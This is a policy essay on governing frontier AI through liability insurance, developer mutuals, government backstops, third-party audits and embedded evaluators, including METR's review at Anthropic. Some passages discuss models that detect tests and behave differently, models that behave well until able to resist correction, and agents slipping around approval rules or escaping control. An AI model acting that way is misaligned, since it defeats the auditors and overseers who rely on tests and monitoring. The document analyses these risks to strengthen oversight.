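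Insurers can make a policyholder more careful in several ways. They can make it pay the first part of any loss, inspect it, require certain practices (possibly including an outside audit), exclude particular activities from coverage, or refuse to pay a claim if it broke the policy's terms. They can also fund research that makes everyone safer. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing body that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. They needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Car insurers later funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and CSIS notes that its crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

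Trout also describes failures in which some insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply only on paper and hide information that could help someone sue them. The think tank CSIS credits cyber insurers with determining what corporate security looked like in practice, but says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what policyholders were doing.

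To explain the difference, Trout first asks whether firms take too little care without insurance. For small risks and for accidents that hurt customers, market pressure already discourages carelessness, so an insurer has little to correct. Insurance could help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where customers exert little pressure and people are especially prone to overconfidence. Frontier AI fits that description. Trout points to the race between developers, the underfunding of safety research, and the optimistic founders who tend to run young companies funded by venture capital.

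Whether insurers use that potential depends on the policyholder, the risk, the type of insurer and the structure of the market. Weil expects competition between insurers to produce accurate prices, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims and one that charges too much loses clients. Trout worries that competing insurers would cut prices to gain market share, and would prefer a single specialised insurer.

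Weil is probably right about common accidents, but Trout's position is stronger for very rare ones. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, an insurer that charges a tenth of the right premium still has a 99% chance of going ten years without a claim. Its managers would seem competent throughout that time and might well retire before anyone discovered the underpricing.

Weil accepts much of this. Premiums will accurately reflect risk only in what Weil calls the insurable layer, meaning harms that are reasonably likely and that private capital can pay for. Above that layer, the insurer is judgment-proof too and has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep direct public oversight of the largest risks.

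Weil also argues that pricing ordinary accidents correctly will help prevent extreme ones, because the same precautions work against both. Securing models against theft, containing them during testing and closely monitoring AI agents would reduce modest claims as well as the risk of disaster. In the invented case, the safeguard would break even for the developer without any insurance if it also halved a 7% yearly chance of a $5 billion accident. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports Weil's argument, since poor containment would matter just as much in a far worse escape. The argument is weaker for failures that have no smaller version. If a model behaves well until it is capable enough to resist correction, the insurer will have no modest claims from which to learn of the danger.

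### What are insurers selling now?

Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and neither mention nor exclude it, so insurers are probably already covering AI losses that they never priced. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), calls this silent coverage. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

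Insurers have started to withdraw coverage for AI risks. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation that AI was used could be enough to remove coverage. Approval does not always lead to an exclusion. AIG obtained the right to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so.

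The insurers have good reasons. Insurance works by pooling losses that mostly happen at different times, as house fires in different cities do. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers also cannot see how a business uses AI and have little idea how large a typical loss will be. CSIS lists losses from AI and related disputes ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, in a case over an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

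A few specialist insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI, with conditions. Beazley asks structured questions about how a customer governs its AI, and Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool that it insures. These policies pay at most about $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Frontier developers can buy more cover than that, but not nearly enough. By October 2025, OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. A policy of that size would raise the yearly value of the invented developer's safeguard by $150,000. The safeguard would need $350 billion of cover to break even, more than a thousand times as much.

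Besides warning investors about insurers' limited capacity, Anthropic said in its October 2026 filing that its own current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that, according to the company, insurers may also lack the expertise. Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly because investors can sue over one they left out, so the warning alone is weak evidence. It is more convincing because insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), which resolved a dispute over books that involved no injuries or wrecked infrastructure.

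OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can have tax and regulatory advantages. But unless the captive passes some of the risk to outside insurers, the firm still pays for its own losses, and no outsider gains a reason to inspect the firm.

CSIS wants to reverse the retreat mainly because it fears that uninsured businesses will stop adopting AI. Promoting adoption can conflict with preventing a catastrophe. Cheaper cover might make each use of AI somewhat safer but still raise the total risk if it leads to many more uses and finances larger models. Requiring developers themselves to carry cover against catastrophes would put pressure on the source of the largest risks.

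### Should the developers insure one another?

Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that insurance policies typically exclude. A broad mandate with low coverage limits would mostly cover routine losses, which customers and ordinary lawsuits already give developers reason to prevent. Under Trout's proposal, a developer could not comply by using a pure captive, an insurer that it owns itself. The aim is to create a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders.

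Property owners have long used mutual insurance against dangers that spread from one property to the next. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the example of Philadelphia, a city of closely packed wooden houses where Benjamin Franklin founded a fire mutual in 1752. The mutual encouraged building in brick and spread better ways of preventing fires. Members had a reason to care how the others built, because they all paid when one house burned.

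A mutual could solve some of the problems that ordinary insurers find hardest with AI, because its members already employ people who understand frontier models. Safety research also becomes more worthwhile for each company when its rivals share the cost. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, a 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist propose that a mutual enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool research. All three work for AIUC, which could gain business from such a scheme. They argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped for the task, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without any expert finding out what went wrong.

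Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Private insurers would not cover American reactors at a price utilities could afford, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended the system to 2065. Insurers formed pools and set premiums for reactors that had never melted down. If one reactor has an accident, the operators of all the others can also receive a bill, known as a retrospective assessment, so each operator has a financial interest in the others' safety.

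A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar plan for frontier AI called shared residual liability, in which developers would jointly owe any damages the responsible company could not pay. According to the post, this would lead them to monitor one another and perhaps to set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite competing fiercely.

Eight developers with $50 billion each would together have $400 billion at stake, exactly enough to justify the safeguard in the invented case. But sharing losses does not by itself give a developer enough reason to buy the safeguard, because it still stands to lose only its own $50 billion. The other seven have to press it to buy, either by charging it a lower premium if it does or by threatening to expel it if it doesn't. A mutual insurer lets them do this, provided that no developer can operate without being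 a member.

The members might not have the money when a disaster happens, however. After a reactor accident, other power stations keep selling electricity, though perhaps under stricter rules. A trillion-dollar AI disaster could lead governments to shut down similar models everywhere and investors to sell their shares in every AI company at once, so all eight members would lose much of their value just when they had to pay. CSIS also points out that the nuclear scheme is narrow. It covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites, under one federal regulator. A frontier model runs inside thousands of businesses, and anyone can copy it if its developer has published the weights.

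The members of a mutual made up of eight fierce competitors might go easy on one another, since strict standards would cost them all money. They might also set terms that only established companies can meet, which would keep out new rivals. A compulsory AI mutual would in effect decide who may train a frontier model, whereas fire insurance in Philadelphia did not give its members control over who could build a house. The government would therefore have to watch the AI mutual's membership rules and prices closely.

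### Who pays for the largest losses?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes layers of insurance. Ordinary insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry shares incident data, agrees on standards and uses tests of AI systems to set prices. Insurers can't set prices from loss records alone, because the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so the records describe outdated systems. For the most extreme risks, such as biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control, the options are a mutual insurer owned by developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

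Many of the people behind this plan have a stake in it. The report's contributors include staff of AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Weil and other academics, and it says that not all of them endorse every claim. The report nevertheless advises ordinary insurers to exclude some of the risk for now, including losses from the failure of an AI provider's underlying model. This is sensible for insurers that want to stay in business, but it means the first layers to be built would leave out the kind of loss that matters most here.

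*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes that developers be required to buy private liability insurance, that an industry pool absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and that the federal government reinsure extreme losses. Trout's mutual would instead concentrate on catastrophes. Trout's approach seems better for prevention, because it gives developers a reason to police one another on risks that nobody else is pricing.

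Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. Investors buy the bond and collect interest, and they lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that the bonds could also push developers towards tougher safety standards. Investors could create that pressure by demanding a higher return from careless developers, but they would have the same difficulty as insurers in telling which developers are careless.

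Governments have usually stepped in when losses of this kind drove private insurers away. Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings in the City of London, to keep terrorism cover available. The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the attacks of September 11. The act requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. If losses from an attack exceed a threshold, insurers pay the first part of the claims and the federal government pays most of the rest, up to an overall limit of $100 billion a year. For losses below certain levels, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through surcharges on commercial insurance premiums.

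The strongest argument for a backstop is that it limits the economic damage after a disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if frightened insurers all withdrew at once, much as construction stalled after September 11 when terrorism cover disappeared. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a backstop in advance but introduce it in stages.

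A backstop can also lead firms to take less care because they expect the government to rescue them, which Trout calls charity hazard. The size of the problem depends on whom the government rescues. If it pays the victims of the hypothetical accident but lets the developer go bankrupt, the safeguard is still worth $25 million to the developer. If it also saves the developer, the safeguard is worth almost nothing to the developer.

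Charging for the backstop would change this. Suppose the government covers all losses above the developer's own $50 billion and charges a fair price of $950 million a year. The safeguard would cut that fee by $475 million and the developer's own expected loss by $25 million. The developer would save $500 million, the same amount as society, so it would buy the safeguard. The terrorism scheme instead collects surcharges after an attack, from businesses that had nothing to do with it. A backstop modelled on it would help victims without making AI developers more careful.

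### Can anyone price a disaster that has never happened?

A mutual and a government fee both require a price, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. Weil replies that insurers have never waited for such records, and that they covered satellite launches before there was a history of satellite losses. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide cover. It can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate, which gives the developer a reason to make evaluation easier. But no insurer could promise to pay for a trillion-dollar accident, as satellite insurers could for a failed launch.

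*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes starting by requiring insurers to estimate the losses from an AI disaster without selling cover for it. Carpenter is a professor of government at Harvard, and none of the three lists a job in insurance. The proposal is based on an annual exercise under the terrorism scheme. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what it would cost and how much they, other insurers and the government would each pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.

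More than 700 insurers may have taken part in 2017, according to Carpenter and colleagues, compared with 57 in a Lloyd's exercise in 2023. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and the programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. One scenario showed, ahead of any real attack, that losses from an attack on nuclear power plants could exceed $240 billion, well over twice the scheme's yearly limit.

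An AI version of the exercise could cover a power grid failure or an engineered disease, and insurers have experience with parts of both. Carpenter and colleagues admit that AI disasters could be larger than anything in the existing exercise and that one could trigger another. They argue that even rough estimates would show where to take precautions, and at this price there seems to be little reason for a government not to try it.

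They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters. That seems too hopeful, because the Treasury chooses the scenario and the insurers estimate only what it would cost if it happened. In the invented case, the insurers could estimate the $1 trillion loss but not the 0.1% annual chance of it, and the decision depends just as much on that chance. If the true chance is 0.01% a year, the safeguard saves society only $50 million, and the developer was right to refuse to spend $200 million on it.

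## Can outside auditors tell whether an advanced AI system is safe?

An insurer can charge less for a safeguard only if it knows that the safeguard exists and works. Courts judging a near miss and customers comparing models need similar information, and developers hold most of it. Outside auditors could supply it if developers let them see enough and cannot decide what they report.

An evaluation tests a model, for example by asking it to break into a practice computer network and recording how far it gets. In an audit, an outside party checks a company's safety claims, systems and practices against a standard, usually running some evaluations as part of the check. The difference matters because a model can do well in every test while its developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a poorly protected server. A thief could then run the model without the filters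 that the testers saw.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for such audits. It defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that could gain business from more auditing, such as the insurer AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions.

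### What happens in an audit?

Suppose a developer claims that no AI agent inside the company can send the weights of its newest model to an outside computer without human approval. The auditor and the developer first have to agree on which systems the audit covers. An auditor who examines only the public chatbot cannot test this claim, because the agents that can reach the weights are internal tools.

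An auditor can assess one system correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer might show auditors its safest system while a riskier one runs elsewhere, or add a new tool a week after the tests. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and a company may protect its public product well but its training servers poorly. The proposed audits would therefore cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

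The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would leave out most institutional disruption, including economic transformation, so a developer could pass even if its products put millions of people out of work.

Next, the auditor needs a standard. The claim about weights is a fairly good one, and much better than "Our safeguards are adequate", because the two sides can agree on what counts as a transfer and an approval. Auditors can also use laws and industry practice, but the industry has few settled practices. The British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, wrote in October 2026 that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices for overseeing frontier systems. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offered to help develop new ones, which could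 later inform formal standards.

To check this claim, the auditor also needs access to a list of the agents and their permissions, the transfer logs, and the staff who handle exceptions. Companies already share secrets of this kind during mergers, using isolated "clean rooms" and teams that stay out of commercial decisions. But an auditor who knows several developers' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two incidents at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Attackers stole a key to public models in March 2026, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive.

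Once auditors have access, they can check a random sample of 400 past transfers for approvals. They can also test the controls directly by having an agent attempt a forbidden transfer in a closed environment.

Suppose two of the 400 transfers have no recorded approval. Someone may have forgotten to fill in a form, or an agent may have found a way around the rule. The auditor must investigate and then judge whether the sample represents the rest. If the developer withholds the relevant records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can.

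The auditor then reports the scope, findings and reasoning, and states how much confidence readers should place in them. The board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public might get a redacted version. The report should also list the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer apply. For example, a finding from May may not hold if the developer gives its agents new permissions in June.

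A bad audit result makes nobody safer unless someone acts on it. The board could delay a release, an insurer could raise the premium, or a regulator could impose a fine. Government supervisors had noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but had not made the bank fix them before it failed in March 2023. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

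### How much confidence can an audit give?

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
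| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper model access, sample logs, interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
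| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as the highest level anyone had achieved. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with significant investment.

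Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. However, METR said in a notice titled *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

Money seems to be a smaller obstacle than finding qualified auditors and getting developers to let them in. Even several million dollars a year is only a few percent of the $200 million cost of the safeguard in the liability section's hypothetical case.

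The levels mostly measure how well the auditor can guard against a developer's mistakes and lies, which is different from knowing how a model will behave. Brundage and colleagues accept that even at AAL-3, the best alignment techniques could have unknown weaknesses. An honest developer could therefore give the auditor full access, pass a very demanding audit and still release a misaligned model, because neither the developer nor the auditor knew what to look for.

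### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

In most industries, companies hire and pay their own auditors. An auditor who finds too many faults may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor.

Enron is the best-known example of how badly outside auditing can fail. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company and also sold it other services. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, more than half of it for those other services. That total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who handled the account. When an Andersen accounting specialist objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen removed the specialist from the account. Enron collapsed in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

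Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and made the lead partner on each audit rotate off after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, now hires the auditor. The act also created a body to inspect the auditors. But companies still pay for their own audits, and Brundage and colleagues note that conflicts of interest have persisted.

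The problem could be worse in AI, because an auditor that specializes in frontier AI may have fewer than ten possible clients, while an accounting firm that loses one client usually has many others.

There is good evidence from pollution control that the rules for paying auditors matter. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In a two-year experiment, economists including Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone randomly assigned auditors to about half of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. An AI regulator could fairly easily copy the random assignment and the central fund. It could also have transfer logs rechecked, but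 not predictions about how a future model will behave.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards short of this. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that developers could not seek out lenient auditors. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. A public-interest body modelled on the one that inspects financial auditors could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation.

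Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee from AI companies. But it accepts model access and free tokens (units of model use), which it also uses for research and engineering, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). An evaluator that needs this access for its other work risks losing it by offending a developer.

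*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR could meet the independence rules that bind accountants.

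The objection about authority seems the most serious, because Anthropic could dismiss METR if it disliked METR's findings, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners. The social ties between METR and Anthropic have not stopped METR from criticising the company in public more than once.

### What does the law require?

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Washington Examiner, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

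The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Each large developer must hire an auditor every year starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but can impose security and confidentiality rules. The auditor then reports whether the developer "substantially complied". The public gets a redacted version of the report, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

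Lawyers at Cooley see a broader shift from making companies describe how they manage risk to making them show that the process works (Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)). But the law has a large gap, because each developer writes its own safety framework and the auditor checks only whether the developer followed it (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026)). This gives every developer a reason to promise less, since one that makes ambitious promises and keeps nine-tenths of them might fail an audit that a developer promising little can easily pass.

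The penalties are also small. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and fines are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). An AAL-2 audit could cost as much as the first fine. For a developer that barely meets the revenue test, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity would probably hurt more, especially if customers or insurers start asking for the reports.

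New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the lobbying against the Illinois bill.

California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law's approach. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but it makes them disclose evidence about those practices and gives government bodies powers to check the industry's claims. The hope is that a few years of disclosures will show legislators which stricter rules would be useful, so that they don't have to legislate without evidence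 or wait for a disaster.

So far, California's approach is better developed for trusting AI companies than for verifying what they say. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI, both of which the law regulates. A third contributor now works at California's emergency services agency.

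*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a federal proposal from November 2026, would go much further. Government agencies would publish a common hazard scale within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have required safeguards, much as laboratories need stricter containment for more dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the AI companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The common scale would remove the incentive the Illinois law gives developers to lower the standard by promising less.

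The models for these examiners are the federal supervisors of large banks and nuclear power plants, and the Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories. Nuclear plants largely pay for their own inspectors, through fees to the regulator, but they cannot choose or dismiss them. If a federal agency appointed the AI examiners and charged the companies for them, it would answer Gyges's complaint about authority without using taxpayers' money. Hiring enough qualified people at government salaries would be difficult. Examiners who spend years inside a company can also start to see things its way, though rotating them, as accounting firms rotate audit partners, would help.

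Developers have started to accept audits voluntarily, and the White House accord on superintelligence includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers start embedded assessments now. Evaluators would work continuously with roughly the access of an employee and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Developers and evaluators would agree in advance on how to escalate a serious concern. The evaluators would first assess how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned.

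### What did METR learn inside Anthropic?

A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, finishing in late October 2026. They examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research, which would leave less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

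METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this partly on an index of benchmark scores, which it estimated had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

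Readers cannot check most of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on missing evidence. But it said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another careful reader might have reached a different conclusion from it.

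Anthropic's reason is reasonable. If the evidence explains how to do AI research twice as fast, publishing it would help every rival speed up. Anthropic would also lose a commercial advantage, and an outsider cannot tell which concern led to any particular redaction. Redaction on this scale is avoidable, however. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's earlier study of whether AI agents inside the companies could escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. A regulator could also read the full evidence in confidence, as Brundage and colleagues propose for the higher levels.

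The access was useful despite the redactions. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed out that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

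The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said that they might already have crossed the threshold.

METR had found a different sort of fault in May. Anthropic's February report argued, based partly on a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence supported it, but judged that the report had not established it.

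### Does good behaviour in a test predict good behaviour elsewhere?

A safety test is less reliable if the system can detect the test and behave differently, which a car in a crash test cannot do. Frontier AI models can often tell that they are being tested, or at least suspect it. Anthropic described its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a 2025 system card, and reported that the model sometimes said it suspected it was being tested.

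That makes good results harder to interpret, though it does not prove that the model's suspicion changed its behavior. A well-aligned model would get the same score as one that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested.

Clean test results can be weaker evidence of safety when a model suspects it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So after 3,000 clean tests, an auditor can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 0.1% of similar cases. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of those 3,000, only 120 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and the upper limit on its misbehaviour rate in such cases is 2.5%.

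Even 0.1% is a weak guarantee for a model in wide use. If its agents carry out a million tasks a day, up to a thousand of those tasks could go wrong, although most of the failures would presumably be minor. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble the conditions the model will meet later. If next year's model has more tools, longer tasks and a real opportunity to avoid correction, this year's 3,000 tests are little evidence of how it will behave.

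Resident examiners could avoid part of the problem by studying records of the models' real work inside the company. Real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, and examiners would see many more cases. But the records would show only past behaviour, and examiners might not recognise misbehaviour that a capable model had tried to hide.

Evaluators disagree about how to respond. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or refute. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are secretly working against their developers, also sells a monitoring product, so it has a commercial interest in the field. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing a personal view, thinks it is too early for this. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers'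 current claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may show only that training taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

Cotra thinks outside investigators should work more like scientists, who form their own hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as they can. Other researchers could then judge both the models and the investigators, and could more easily spot an evaluator who is too friendly to developers. Competing developers could also copy one another's safety methods, which they rarely share in private. The November redactions show that current practice is far from this, at least for research that rivals could use.

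Apollo's approach suits claims about what a company does, while Cotra's suits claims about what a model will do. Public policy needs both, but for now only Apollo's can support a fine or a lower insurance premium, because courts and insurers need findings that a second auditor would probably reproduce.

### Which claims can an audit check?

| A developer's claim | Evidence that bears on it | How well an audit can check it |
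|---|---|---|
| Only approved staff can reach the weights | Permissions, access logs, attempted break-ins | Well |
| We ran the tests we promised before release | Dated records; repeating a sample of the tests | Well |
| We have not hidden a large training run | A full account of the company's computing power | Well only at the highest levels of access |
| The model cannot help someone make a biological weapon | Expert attempts with the safeguards switched off | Partly, since better testers might succeed |
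| The model will stay under control in new conditions | Past behaviour, and imperfect ways of inspecting the model | Poorly |

The first two claims concern past events that left records, so an auditor with enough access can usually tell whether they are true. These claims cover much of the danger from misuse, because stolen weights and skipped tests are two of the easier ways for a dangerous model to reach an attacker.

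The last claim matters most for extreme misalignment, and more access to the company's files will not settle it. But an auditor can check the more modest claim that if a model did start to misbehave, the company would notice and could stop it. The auditor could stage a harmless violation without warning the security team and time how long the team takes to detect it and shut the agent down. If that takes three days, the developer has a problem it can fix, whether or not its models are misaligned. The result would apply only to models whose misbehavior is no better hidden than the staged violation, so the auditor would have to repeat the exercise with each new generation and make it harder each time.

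## What can governments and companies do together, and who ends up in control?

An auditor can report that a company took three days to notice a rogue agent but cannot make the company switch it off, whereas a government can if it finds out in time. Most of the people who could alert the government work for the company. Nearly every serious plan for frontier AI therefore has governments and companies share the testing, but the plans disagree about who makes the final decision.

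### What does each side bring?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a nerve agent. Its staff can switch off the safeguards and collect the model's answers, but they may not know which steps past weapons programmes failed at, because governments keep such details secret. Government weapons scientists do know, so they could grade the answers and tell the developer which ones remove a real obstacle, without explaining why.

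OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on June 2, lists several things that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments, the ability to coordinate with other countries, and expertise in cybersecurity and in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Legal power also belongs on the list, because only a state can demand documents, fine a company or order it to shut a model down.

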